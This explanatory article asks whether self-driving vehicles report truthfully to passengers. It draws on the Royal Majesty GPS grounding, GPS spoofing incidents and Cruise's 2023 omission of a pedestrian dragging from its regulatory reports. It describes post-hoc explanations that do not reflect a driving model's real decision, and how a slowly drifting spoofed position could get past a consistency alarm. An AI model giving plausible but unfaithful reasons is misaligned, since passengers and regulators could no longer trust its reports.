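# Can a self-driving vehicle be trusted to tell its passengers the truth about its route and condition?

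## What a vehicle reports, and what makes a report trustworthy

A self-driving vehicle is a car, ship or other craft in which software does some or all of the work of a driver or crew. In a car without a driver, passengers get answers from a screen, an app or a synthetic voice. A *route report* gives the vehicle's position, destination, route and arrival time. A *state report* describes the vehicle's condition, such as a faulty sensor or a collision. A *stated reason* explains a manoeuvre or a choice of route. Any of these can be false, and the passenger often has little other information.

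### One ride

A reporter for the Times of San Diego (2026) took an ordinary ride in August 2026 with Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The car drove from Balboa Park to Normal Heights and back. It braked quickly when a man stepped into a crosswalk, and it stayed still while the reporter fumbled with a seat belt. When the reporter lingered afterwards to talk to a Waymo employee, a human voice asked over the speakers whether everything was OK. Such rides are no longer rare. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, based on data published by the state's utilities regulator.

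Once someone requests a car, Waymo's map shows the car's route to the passenger in green and the planned route to the destination in blue, according to a company help page. Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, an interview with Waymo's head of design research from the service's first months, describes the screen inside the car. The screen showed the destination, the arrival time, the surrounding buildings and the car's path in green. A "status layer" added speed limits, trip progress and short messages on why the car had stopped, such as that it was waiting for pedestrians to clear. The interview mentions little about the car's own condition beyond an alert for an open door.

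Waymo has since redesigned this. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes three screens whose content depends on who sits where, and a "Calm Mode" that keeps trip information to a minimum. Tesla also shows its robotaxi riders their trip progress on an app and a touchscreen.

People would ask for more information if they could. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, showed 17 people videos of drives, some ending in crashes or near-crashes, and collected over 300 questions they wanted to ask the car. Some were about the route ("Where are we?"), and after something went wrong, many were about the car's condition ("Are your sensors working?"). The largest group, about 24%, came from people trying to decide whether they could trust the car again.

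### From sensor to screen

Following one such answer from its origin shows where these answers can go wrong. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) sets out the classical chain of software modules. Here is that chain for a stop at a crosswalk, with a safety check that Waymo adds and, at the end, the passenger's screen.

1. **Sensors.** Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), wheel encoders and satellite receivers collect raw measurements. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies the geometry of the scene, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain or fog.
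2. **State estimate.** Software combines the measurements with a stored map into a best guess of the car's position, its motion and its surroundings. In the open-source system that *Txt2Sce* (2025) takes as its example, one module estimates the car's position and velocity. Another detects and classifies objects, so that a cluster of laser points becomes a pedestrian, and the classical chain then adds a forecast of where that pedestrian will be over the next few seconds.
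3. **Planner.** This part chooses a trajectory, the car's path over the next few seconds. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that the planning module generally does not plan the full route, only a short stretch towards an intermediate point. The blue line across the city and the green path in front of the car therefore answer different questions, and one can be right while the other is out of date.
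4. **Check.** At Waymo a separate layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that fail.
5. **Controls.** The trajectory becomes commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.
6. **Display.** Another program takes some of what the earlier steps produced and turns it into pictures, sentences or speech.

The commands that stop the car do not pass through the passenger screen, so the screen can be wrong even when the car is driving well. Designers decide how much data from the driving system a display or voice assistant receives. Waymo's new assistant, for example, has no access to real-time driving data.

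Some vehicles lack several of these joints. In end-to-end driving, as Nebot and Berrio Perez explain, a single neural network takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration. Such a network may have no list of objects for a screen to display unless its designers build one in. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise in which the company trains its model end to end but also has it produce explicit objects and road elements, partly so that the separate check has something to test. Other developers have the driving model write out its reasons in words, which raises other problems.

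### Four ways for a report to be false

*Honest error* enters at the sensors and the state estimate. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) puts it in one line:

PEM(W) = W + ε

Here PEM stands for "perception error model", W is the actual environment and ε is the error that sensing and perception introduce. The error may be random noise, a bias within some bound, or a sudden jump. Everything downstream receives only the sum, not W itself. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, explains that each module relies on the previous module's output being correct, so an error in perception carries over into planning and control. The error also carries over to the screen. If the state estimate puts the car one street too far north, the planner steers for that street and the map shows the car on it. Their agreement is not evidence that the position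 is right, because both rely on the same estimate. An arrival time that turns out wrong because of traffic is also an honest error, but it comes from a forecast.

*Omission* happens between the state estimate and the display, when somebody decides what to leave out. Every screen leaves out nearly everything, usually harmlessly, but an omission misleads when the missing item would have changed what a passenger believes about something that matters. Google Design's interview includes a borderline case. Waymo at first drew both pedestrians and nearby vehicles with the lidar's laser points. Laser points come back only from surfaces that face the sensor, so the vehicles looked half-finished. The designers worried that this would make riders doubt the technology, so they replaced the vehicles' points with flat blue rectangles. A rectangle accurately shows that the software has found a vehicle there,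 but it hides how much of that vehicle the lidar measured.

A vehicle can give *an explanation made up after the fact* when one component stops the car and another writes the sentence about the stop, because nothing forces the sentence to match the cause. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it post-hoc rationalization when a text looks like reasoning but a separate planner produced the action. In Waymo's chain, a stop can have several causes, so the sentence could give the wrong one. The planner may have yielded to a pedestrian, or the check may have blocked a trajectory for an unrelated reason while a pedestrian happened to stand nearby.

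*Deliberate deception* requires a person or organisation that knows the fact and arranges for the passenger to believe something else. Whether software alone could do this is a harder question, but the passenger's problem is the same either way. Deception can enter at any stage of the reporting. An outsider can feed false signals to the sensors, causing the vehicle to report something false by mistake. The operator, meaning the company or crew responsible for the vehicle, can more easily alter the display, because changing a sentence there doesn't affect the driving.

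The distinctions matter for assigning blame and fixing the problem. Engineers can recalibrate a biased sensor, but an operator that lies has to be dealt with by a regulator. During the ride, the passenger can't tell the four cases apart, because the screen shows the same "All systems normal" whether a sensor has failed undetected, the designers decided not to show sensor faults, a text generator produced the likeliest phrase, or the company ordered the message.

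A passenger can check some of the vehicle's reports by looking out of the window. The reporter in Balboa Park saw the man in the crosswalk, and a street sign can confirm the car's position. But the sensors cover all directions, including areas a passenger can't see from the back seat, and a passenger can't tell by looking that a radar is miscalibrated. Waymo's *In-car features* describes a Support button that connects the passenger to a person, but that person presumably relies on data from the same car.

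### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, defines two established terms for judging stated reasons. An explanation's *plausibility* is how convincing it is to people, and its *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The paper gives the example of a text generator that learns from sample explanations and then comments on another model's decisions. This training makes the text convincing but doesn't guarantee that it is faithful.

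The experiment by Molaei and her colleagues contains an extreme example of an unfaithful explanation. Participants believed they were talking to an autonomous vehicle, but a hidden researcher typed the answers, using experts' notes on videos of cars with human drivers. One participant asked why the car had moved into the centre lane and got the reply "I was trying not to get hit by the vehicle behind me." The participant accepted this and went on to ask about the other vehicle's distance and the lane to the right. The reply may well be true of the human driver, but it cannot be a faithful account of a decision by software, because no software was driving.

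This was a legitimate research method, and it suited the team's aim of learning what people ask. In a second experiment with 83 people, a language model answered from the same sort of notes. Participants who got a written explanation as well as answers to their questions understood the driving events better than those who only watched the videos. Explanations could improve that understanding even if they had no connection to any driving system. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) makes the general point that user studies can assess whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive users about how a model works.

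Faithfulness is hard to measure even for specialists. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) found no agreed metric for it. The reason, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), is that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

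### A test for any report

A vehicle's report about its route, its condition or its reasons is evidence for a fact only if the vehicle would have been less likely to make that report had the fact been different. This holds regardless of how the report sounds or what anyone intended.

Probability theory makes this exact. Take the fact in question to be a fault in the vehicle. The *likelihood ratio* of a report is

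P(report, given a fault) ÷ P(report, given no fault)

and the odds of a fault after the report are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio below 1 makes a fault less likely. A ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing.

Suppose that 1% of rides have a fault, so that the odds are 1 to 99. A monitoring system displays "all normal" in 99% of sound rides and, because it misses some faults, in 20% of faulty ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.2. The message cuts the odds to roughly a fifth, and the chance of a fault falls from 1% to about 0.2%. Now replace the system with a recorded voice that announces "all normal" on every ride. Its ratio is 1 ÷ 1, and the chance of a fault stays at 1%. Counting 10,000 rides gives the same result:

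| | "All normal" in the 100 faulty rides | "All normal" in the 9,900 sound rides | Chance of a fault after "all normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring system | 20 | 9,801 | 20 in 9,821, about 0.2% |
| Recorded voice | 100 | 9,900 | 100 in 10,000, exactly 1% |

The recorded voice is correct in 9,900 rides out of 10,000, slightly more than the monitoring system, which is correct in 9,881 (it misses 20 faults and raises 99 false alarms). A company could truthfully advertise the voice as 99% accurate. But the voice never raises an alarm, whether or not there is a fault, and this shows only in the faulty rides. When the monitoring system raises an alarm, the chance of a fault rises from 1% to about 45% (80 of 179 alarms).

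Reassurance can even be evidence of a fault. If a vehicle's voice says "all normal" unprompted in 5% of rides without a fault and 50% of rides with one, perhaps because its designers wanted to calm people after a jolt, the message is ten times as likely when there is a fault. Hearing it then raises the chance of a fault from about 1% to about 9%. Likewise, the absence of a warning is informative only if the screen would have shown one had there been a fault.

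A vehicle can give a reason that accurately describes the scene but doesn't explain its behavior. For example, a display program might print "waiting for pedestrians" whenever the car is standing still and the state estimate contains a pedestrian close by. The message is then good evidence that a pedestrian is there, but not evidence of why the car stopped, since the same words would have appeared if the car had stopped for another reason. An engineer can investigate the cause with a *counterfactual test*, which involves deleting the pedestrian from the recorded scene, running the driving software again and seeing whether the car still stops. If it does, the pedestrian was not needed for the stop, and the stated reason was at best incomplete.

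A passenger can do none of this from the back seat. The example depends mainly on the 20% figure, the share of faulty rides in which the system still displays "all normal", which cannot be estimated from a single ride. Estimating it requires a set of rides in which something went wrong, and a way of identifying those faults without relying on the system's own report.

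## The Royal Majesty, 1995: a ship that showed a false position for 34 hours

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island. The map on the bridge showed the ship on its planned track, about 17 miles away. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Miles in this section are nautical miles of 1,852 metres, and a knot is one nautical mile per hour.

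The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the grounding, hearing the officers' testimony and testing the equipment. Its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes clear weather, a calm sea and a ship on which everything worked except one cable connection. An autopilot had steered nearly the whole way. It took the ship's position from a satellite receiver, compared it with a programmed track and corrected the course for wind and current, while the officers supervised from a console.

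### The cable and the receiver

The GPS receiver's antenna stood on the roof of the bridge, where the cruise line had moved it that February to stop brief losses of signal. The cable lay unprotected where crew members sometimes walked, and somebody had painted over it at least twice. About 52 minutes after the ship left the pier, the cable came far enough out of its connector to cut off the satellite data. The data returned for less than three minutes and then stopped for good at 1:11 p.m. Investigators could time the failure because an early event recorder on the bridge printed the receiver's course and speed. From then until the ship reached Boston, it alternately printed courses of 197° and 0°, while the ship was steering about 336°.

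Raytheon, the manufacturer, had designed the receiver in the 1980s, before the satellite system was fully operational, with *dead reckoning* as a fallback. This method starts from the last known position and adds the distance and direction travelled since, as measured by the ship's speed log and gyrocompass. On the Royal Majesty, the calculation did not account for wind or current pushing the ship sideways, and each hour's error carried over into the next.

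When it switched to dead reckoning, the receiver did four things:

- It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm.
- It displayed "SOL", meaning that it had no satellite solution, and "DR" for dead reckoning. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* puts these marks at about a sixth of the size of the coordinates beside them.
- It changed a flag in the data it sent to the autopilot from "valid" to "invalid".
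- It closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

The receiver sat on a chart table behind a wall, about 15 feet from the console, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter sent to shipping associations two months after the accident. The officers still went there every hour to copy the coordinates onto a paper chart. They testified that they knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant but had not seen either on this voyage. Both had often appeared during the earlier, harmless signal losses, and the NTSB suggests that the officers had learned to pay them little attention.

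The autopilot received the invalid-data flag but ignored it. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the National Marine Electronics Association, which wrote the data standard, explains why. The standard had no mode code for dead reckoning, so Raytheon labelled both satellite and dead-reckoning data "GP", for GPS, and used the flag to tell them apart. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, didn't program it to read the flag because it assumed that anything labelled "GP" came from satellites, and that a failed receiver would send blanks or a position that had stopped changing. The NTSB held that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the flag, since the company claimed compatibility with a standard that included it.

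The failure might have been safer if the receiver had also lost its speed and heading inputs. When investigators cut off those inputs along with the satellite data in a bench test after the accident, the position it sent out froze, a fault STN Atlas had designed its alarm to catch. On the voyage, the fallback kept the coordinates moving at a believable speed and in a believable direction.

### Two calculations from the same instruments

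The autopilot checked the receiver's position against its own dead reckoning. If the two were within 200 metres of each other, it accepted the receiver's position and restarted its own calculation from there. If not, it sounded a loud alarm. A second alarm would sound if the receiver's position was more than 200 metres from the planned track.

With a working antenna, the first comparison set satellite data against the ship's own instruments. After 1:11 p.m. the receiver was also using those instruments. Call the drift caused by wind and current *d*:

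receiver's position = dead-reckoned position

autopilot's position = dead-reckoned position

actual position = dead-reckoned position + *d*

The alarm measured the difference between the first two, which stayed near zero however large *d* became. Professional Mariner calls this comparing a position with its "maternal twin". The off-track alarm could not detect the error either, because the autopilot was steering to keep the reported position on the track. The alarms were about as likely to be silent with this fault as without it (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so the officers could not learn from their silence whether the fault was present.

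The drift itself was slow:

17 miles ÷ 34 hours = 0.5 knots, or 926 metres per hour

200 metres ÷ 926 metres per hour = 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes

With an accurate independent position to compare against, the 200-metre limit would have triggered an alarm about 13 minutes after the satellite data stopped, less than an hour and a half out of port. This assumes a steady drift over 34 hours, roughly the whole voyage. Counting from the final loss of data gives 33 hours and barely changes the result. The drift speed is plausible because the NTSB estimates that the wind could have raised a current of 0.32 knots, enough for 10 or 11 of the 17 miles, and that wind on the ship's tall superstructure added to the drift.

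The *Royal Majesty* could also find its position without GPS. It had a working receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio signals from stations on land. The GPS and Loran-C receivers both sent positions to the autopilot, but it could use and display only one at a time, and the crew had selected GPS.

Loran-C was less precise, so a comparison with it would have needed a looser limit. The navigator expected the two systems to agree within half a mile to a mile near Bermuda and within about 500 metres near the American coast. If the limit had been two miles, and the Loran-C position had started a mile off in the direction that hid the drift, the drift would have had to reach three miles to trigger the alarm. At half a knot, that takes six hours, so the alarm would have sounded at about 7 p.m. on 9 June, more than 27 hours before the grounding.

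An officer could have made the same comparison by eye. The chief officer testified that he did so at 5 and 6 p.m. on the last day and found the Loran-C position about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to believe, because the ship had drifted west-southwest, and at a steady half-knot the gap would have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB found no evidence of a fault in the Loran-C receiver, which showed the correct position after the grounding. It concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

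### What the officers saw

At about 6:45 p.m. the chief officer picked up a radar target close to where the map showed the BA buoy, which marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target passed a mile and a half to port. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the BA buoy. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck some 15 miles from the BA buoy, and it was probably a coincidence that it appeared at the expected time and place.

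The second officer took over at 8 p.m. Around half past eight, the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which normally can't be seen from the traffic lanes about 30 miles away. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. Minutes later, the crew of a fishing boat radioed a "cruise boat" and gave the coordinates where they saw the ship. The fishermen agreed among themselves, in Portuguese, that it was going the wrong way. Their coordinates were correct, but they were about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was, so they seemed to be another ship's. The NTSB considers it reasonable that he did not reply, given that distance and because the call did not sound urgent.

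The captain telephoned at about 9:45 to ask whether the second officer had seen the next buoy, BB. The second officer said he had, but later testified that he had not. He had "checked the GPS and was on track", and thought that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy. Shortly after 10:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, a sign of shallows, and again the second officer did not act. The radar in use was set to a range of six miles. Moments before the ship grounded at 10:25, the captain switched on a second radar with a range of 12 miles and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away.

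The captain visited the bridge repeatedly, looked at the map and the paper chart, and asked about both buoys. But the map and the chart both used coordinates from the same GPS receiver, which had a loose cable. The chief officer had accepted the first buoy because the GPS position made it likely, and the second officer had invented the sighting of the other for the same reason. All four apparent confirmations therefore depended on that one receiver.

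The depth sounder worked independently of the navigation systems. The crew normally set its alarm to sound at less than three metres of water under the keel, but on this voyage they had left it at zero, the setting used in port to stop it from sounding continuously. At the usual setting, it might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

### Blame and remedies

The NTSB's finding of probable cause has four parts: the officers relied too much on the automation, the cruise line had not trained them properly in it, the bridge system and the procedures for using it were deficient, and the second officer ignored several signs that the ship was off course. The agency also listed inadequate international standards as a contributing factor.

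Professional Mariner objects that this concentrates on automation and almost ignores basic seamanship. Plotting Loran-C positions, watching the depth and using a longer radar range were all routine, and any one of them would have alerted the watch. The objection is fair to the statement of probable cause but less fair to the NTSB's full report, which criticises each of those omissions. Better seamanship also would not have removed the design fault. The officers had used this GPS receiver for more than three years and found it reliable. When its signal had failed before, the map had usually jumped about and the autopilot's alarm had sounded, so they had some reason to take a steady map and a silent alarm as signs that the GPS was working. Another crew with the same experience could have made the same mistake.

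The NTSB recommended changes to the equipment as well as to training and watchkeeping:

- STN Atlas should build bridge systems that compare several independent position receivers and alert the crew when a receiver's accuracy or mode changes.
- Raytheon should make its alarms continue until somebody silences them.
- The electronics association should add an explicit code for dead-reckoned positions to its standard.
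- International standards should require designers to work through the ways each component can fail and what the rest of the system would then do.

The cruise line, meanwhile, had replaced the receiver with a model that could not dead-reckon. When the new receiver loses the satellite signal, it sends blank data, and the NTSB expected this to set off the autopilot's alarm immediately. The crew gets less information during an outage but knows that the position is missing.

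### Jamming and spoofing

A ship can now lose its satellite position, or receive a false one, even with every cable intact. *Jamming* drowns the satellite signals in radio noise, so the receiver can't calculate a position. *Spoofing* transmits imitation signals that make a working receiver calculate a wrong position. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) cites the shipping intelligence firm Windward's count of more than 1,100 commercial ships with disrupted navigation on 28 February 2026, the day of the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran. Some of the ships' systems placed them at airports or at a nuclear power plant.

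Spoofing can also follow jamming. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains that strong jamming first makes receivers lose the true signals. The receivers then search for anything that resembles a satellite and lock on to the louder imitation. A position that comes back after an outage therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it. Faragher attributes two groundings and a collision in 2025 to interference with satellite navigation.

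One suspected case is the container ship *MSC Antonia*, which ran aground off Jeddah on 10 May 2025. According to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025), the ship's broadcast position had jumped around beforehand and at one point was some 80 km inland. Outside analysts blame spoofing, but Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the ship's owner had not publicly confirmed it.

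An incident off California shows both kinds of failure. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes how seven ships approaching Long Beach late on 29 January 2026 reported GPS outages by radio. One container ship's broadcasts showed sudden jumps and a speed of more than 100 knots. Another vessel's broadcasts stopped for nearly an hour, probably because it had no valid position to send. The minutes of the local harbour safety committee list a GPS testing event as the likely cause. All the ships reached port safely.

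The missing broadcasts were obvious, and calculating the speed between reported positions exposes the jumps, since no container ship travels at 100 knots. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot would probably have caught those jumps too, because it compared each position it received with its own estimate from the ship's gyrocompass and speed log, which spoofing does not affect. An attacker could still get past it by shifting the false position gradually. The autopilot restarted its dead reckoning from every position it accepted, so shifts of ten metres between comparisons would stay well below the 200-metre limit but could add up to miles.

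A second position source may be independent of the first for some faults but not others. The NTSB's 1995 letter suggested several remedies, including feeding the autopilot from several GPS receivers. A second receiver with its own antenna would have exposed the loose cable, but spoofing can make both receivers report a false position at once.

| Fault | Alarm for missing data | Comparison with the ship's dead reckoning | Second GPS receiver | Radar, depth or landmarks |
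|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming; receiver sends blanks | Catches it | Has nothing to compare | Probably fails too | Can replace the lost position |
| Broken antenna cable; receiver dead-reckons | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Spoofing with a sudden jump | Misses it | Catches it | May be fooled too | Catches it |
| Spoofing with a slow drift | Misses it | Misses it if restarted at each fix | May be fooled too | Catches it once the error is large enough |

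Jamming can also cause the failure in the second row if the receiver loses its signal and switches to dead reckoning without a clear warning. A second receiver of the same model would probably do the same, so both could show the same wrong position.

The checks in the last column work only where there is something to observe. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* points out that the open ocean has few landmarks, and that ships near the shore have plenty but little room for error. A car in a city nearly always has buildings and kerbs nearby to check its position against.

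## Cruise and Tesla: two crashes in which the company held the vehicle's record

After the *Royal Majesty* grounded, a public agency inspected the ship, tested its receiver and read the printout from the bridge. When a car crashes, the best evidence of what its software detected and did is often in a computer that only the manufacturer or operator can easily read, so the company gives the first account of the crash. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car misjudged its own situation, and the company then left the worst part of the crash out of its reports. After a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, Tesla said it could not find data that was still in the car.

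### A frontal impact classified as a side impact

The most detailed account of the San Francisco crash is a regulatory filing by Cruise (2024), General Motors' former driverless taxi company. The filing contains a report on the company's conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Together they document a driverless car misjudging its own state.

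At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with no passengers and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light at Fifth and Market Streets. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She had cleared the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's when the Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the Cruise car's video, sensor data and software records. The times below count from the Cruise car's first contact with her.

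| Seconds | Event | What the Cruise car's software did |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 21.7 mph | Tracked both, but did not predict that either would enter the car's path |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | Tracked her only intermittently |
| −0.3 | The car is almost upon her | Classified her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The car is travelling at about 19.1 mph | Detected occupied space ahead, and began to brake and steer right |
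| 0 | The car hits her at about 18.6 mph | Detected a collision, but placed it on the car's side |
| +1.78 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second | Prepared to pull over |
| +1.83 | The car moves off, dragging her | Looked for a stopping place at the edge of the road |
| +5.8 | One wheel has turned differently from the others | Registered a degraded state and ordered an immediate stop |
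| +8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | |

Two errors in the state estimate set the car moving again. The first was the location of the impact. The software located collisions using lidar tracking data from the moment before contact. The woman was lying mostly out of the sensors' view, and they could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It therefore registered a side collision, which triggered a pullover to the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal collision.

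The second error was about the car's own position. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have completed the manoeuvre by staying where it was. But its stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the place as a valid stop.

The car responded this way because it had lost track of the pedestrian's position, and its collision detector depended on that tracking. Losing the label "pedestrian" made no difference, according to Exponent, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle the same way after a collision. The ship's alarm had a similar weakness, since it depended on the same instruments as the position it was checking.

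The car had other evidence of her presence. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. At 3.8 seconds the traction control activated because her body was resisting the car's motion. The car finally stopped because the difference in wheel rotation put it in a "degraded state", Cruise's term for one or more failures in the car's own systems. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure that could have contributed to the crash, so the car seems to have stopped because it treated her effect on a wheel as a malfunction. Otherwise, it could have kept driving for up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

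A display of the car's condition would have helped little here. The car was not in a degraded state just before the crash, so "all systems normal" would have accurately described its equipment. Six seconds after the impact, a fault message would have correctly indicated a problem but directed attention to the car rather than the person underneath it.

Exponent thinks that neither the car nor a reasonable human driver could have been expected to avoid the first impact. The car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which was the moment she landed in its lane. People typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. As for the second movement, Exponent thinks an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A Stanford CIS (2024) commentary describes Exponent as known for its work with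 defendants. That is a reason for some caution about the first conclusion, which favours Cruise, but hardly any about the second, which does not.

### What Cruise told reporters

The car's mistake about the side impact does not explain Cruise's later silence about the dragging, because the video and motion data recorded the second movement correctly and Cruise's staff worked out within hours what had happened.

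Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and senior executives concentrated on correcting them. At 12:16 a.m. the communications team, which did not yet know about the dragging, drafted a line for reporters: "The AV came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian." At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told colleagues on an internal channel that the car might have moved one or two car lengths with the woman beneath it. He had inferred this from data the car sent to Cruise's remote-assistance centre. The crisis team discussed it at 6 a.m. in a meeting of more than 100 people, as did senior leadership at 6:45.

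The leaders decided not to change the public statement. Well into the afternoon, staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop, and CNBC, ABC News and Engadget published versions of that account. Staff also showed reporters a 21-second video that ended before the dragging. One employee wrote in a message that the leadership was inclined not to share more "unless we're backed into a corner."

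Read literally, the line is partly true, since the car did stop for a fraction of a second. But Cruise issued the same line before and after it learned about the dragging, so a reporter who received it at noon could not tell from it whether the car had moved again. Cruise removed the line from its briefing notes only on 13 October, after one of its lawyers objected.

### What Cruise told regulators

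Cruise met several public bodies on 3 October and followed the same plan with each. Wood would play the full 45-second video from nine cameras, and the team would answer questions. Quinn Emanuel calls this the "video speaks for itself" approach.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, met Cruise at 10:30 a.m. In the preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly." During the presentation, Wood's internet connection kept failing. At least two participants recalled that he paused the video at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. No one from Cruise mentioned the dragging. According to some participants, Wood said that the last thing one would want was to move with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably talking about the rescue, when firefighters had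 told Cruise to keep the car still, but the remark could easily have left the wrong impression. Afterwards, a Cruise lawyer wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. Cruise sent NHTSA the file at 1:40 p.m.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, met Cruise an hour after NHTSA did. The two sides disagree about how much of the crash video Cruise showed. The DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended recall the full video being played, with interruptions, but one agrees with the DMV. A forensic examination of Wood's computer could not settle the matter. Quinn Emanuel thinks Wood probably played or tried to play the full video, but that the officials probably could not see the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency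 and received the video on 13 October.

At a 3:30 p.m. meeting with San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, Wood played the video up to half a dozen times without interruption. It showed enough that the officials asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees in the room had never seen the full video, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning."

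So the earlier audiences' silence was weak evidence that they had understood. An official who had seen the dragging would probably have asked about it, but one whose screen had frozen wouldn't have known to ask. Some Cruise employees noticed the lack of questions. Two people told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague had been relieved after the DMV meeting, and one recalled the words "we dodged a bullet."

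Cruise's first written report to NHTSA omitted the vehicle's second movement, when it dragged the pedestrian, even though a written report does not depend on an internet connection. NHTSA's rules required a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise had a paralegal draft the report, and he said he did not know about the dragging. Two lawyers and a communications director received the draft, but nobody raised the omission before Cruise sent the report on the afternoon of 3 October.

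Cruise's second report to the regulator, on 10 October, contained a false statement because of an ordinary misunderstanding. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates on the incident, particularly on the pedestrian's condition. One of them replied "Unfortunately no," meaning he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, checked a database and reported that there were no updates. Forbes had reported the dragging four days earlier, based on what a local politician had said. Cruise did not include the dragging until its third report, on 3 November, and did so at GM's urging.

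Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer approve every such report, and that Cruise amend its reports as it learned more. Someone who knew the engineering findings would then have checked each report before it reached the regulator.

### Intent and penalties

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement, and found that the evidence to date did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It argued mainly that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would be unlikely to have sent the full video to NHTSA and shown it to city officials on the same day. The argument has some force, but the law firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview any of the regulators.

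Ten months later Cruise accepted a harsher account. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, reports that prosecutors charged the company with providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. Cruise agreed to a *deferred prosecution*, in which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company keeps to agreed terms.

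The two accounts overlap only partly, because the law firm examined how individual employees acted across many meetings, while the charge concerned a written report submitted to one agency. A company may also settle to avoid the risk of a trial. Still, a company's admission against its own interest is stronger evidence about that report than an inquiry the company commissioned.

The main consequences were these:

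- **Permits.** The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing both the car's behaviour and the company's omission.
- **Recall.** In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA that an update would have kept the car still after the collision.
- **Civil fine.** NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*.
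- **Criminal fine.** The deferred prosecution agreement carried a $500,000 fine. It runs for three years, as Claims Journal (2024) notes, and requires annual reports to prosecutors, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

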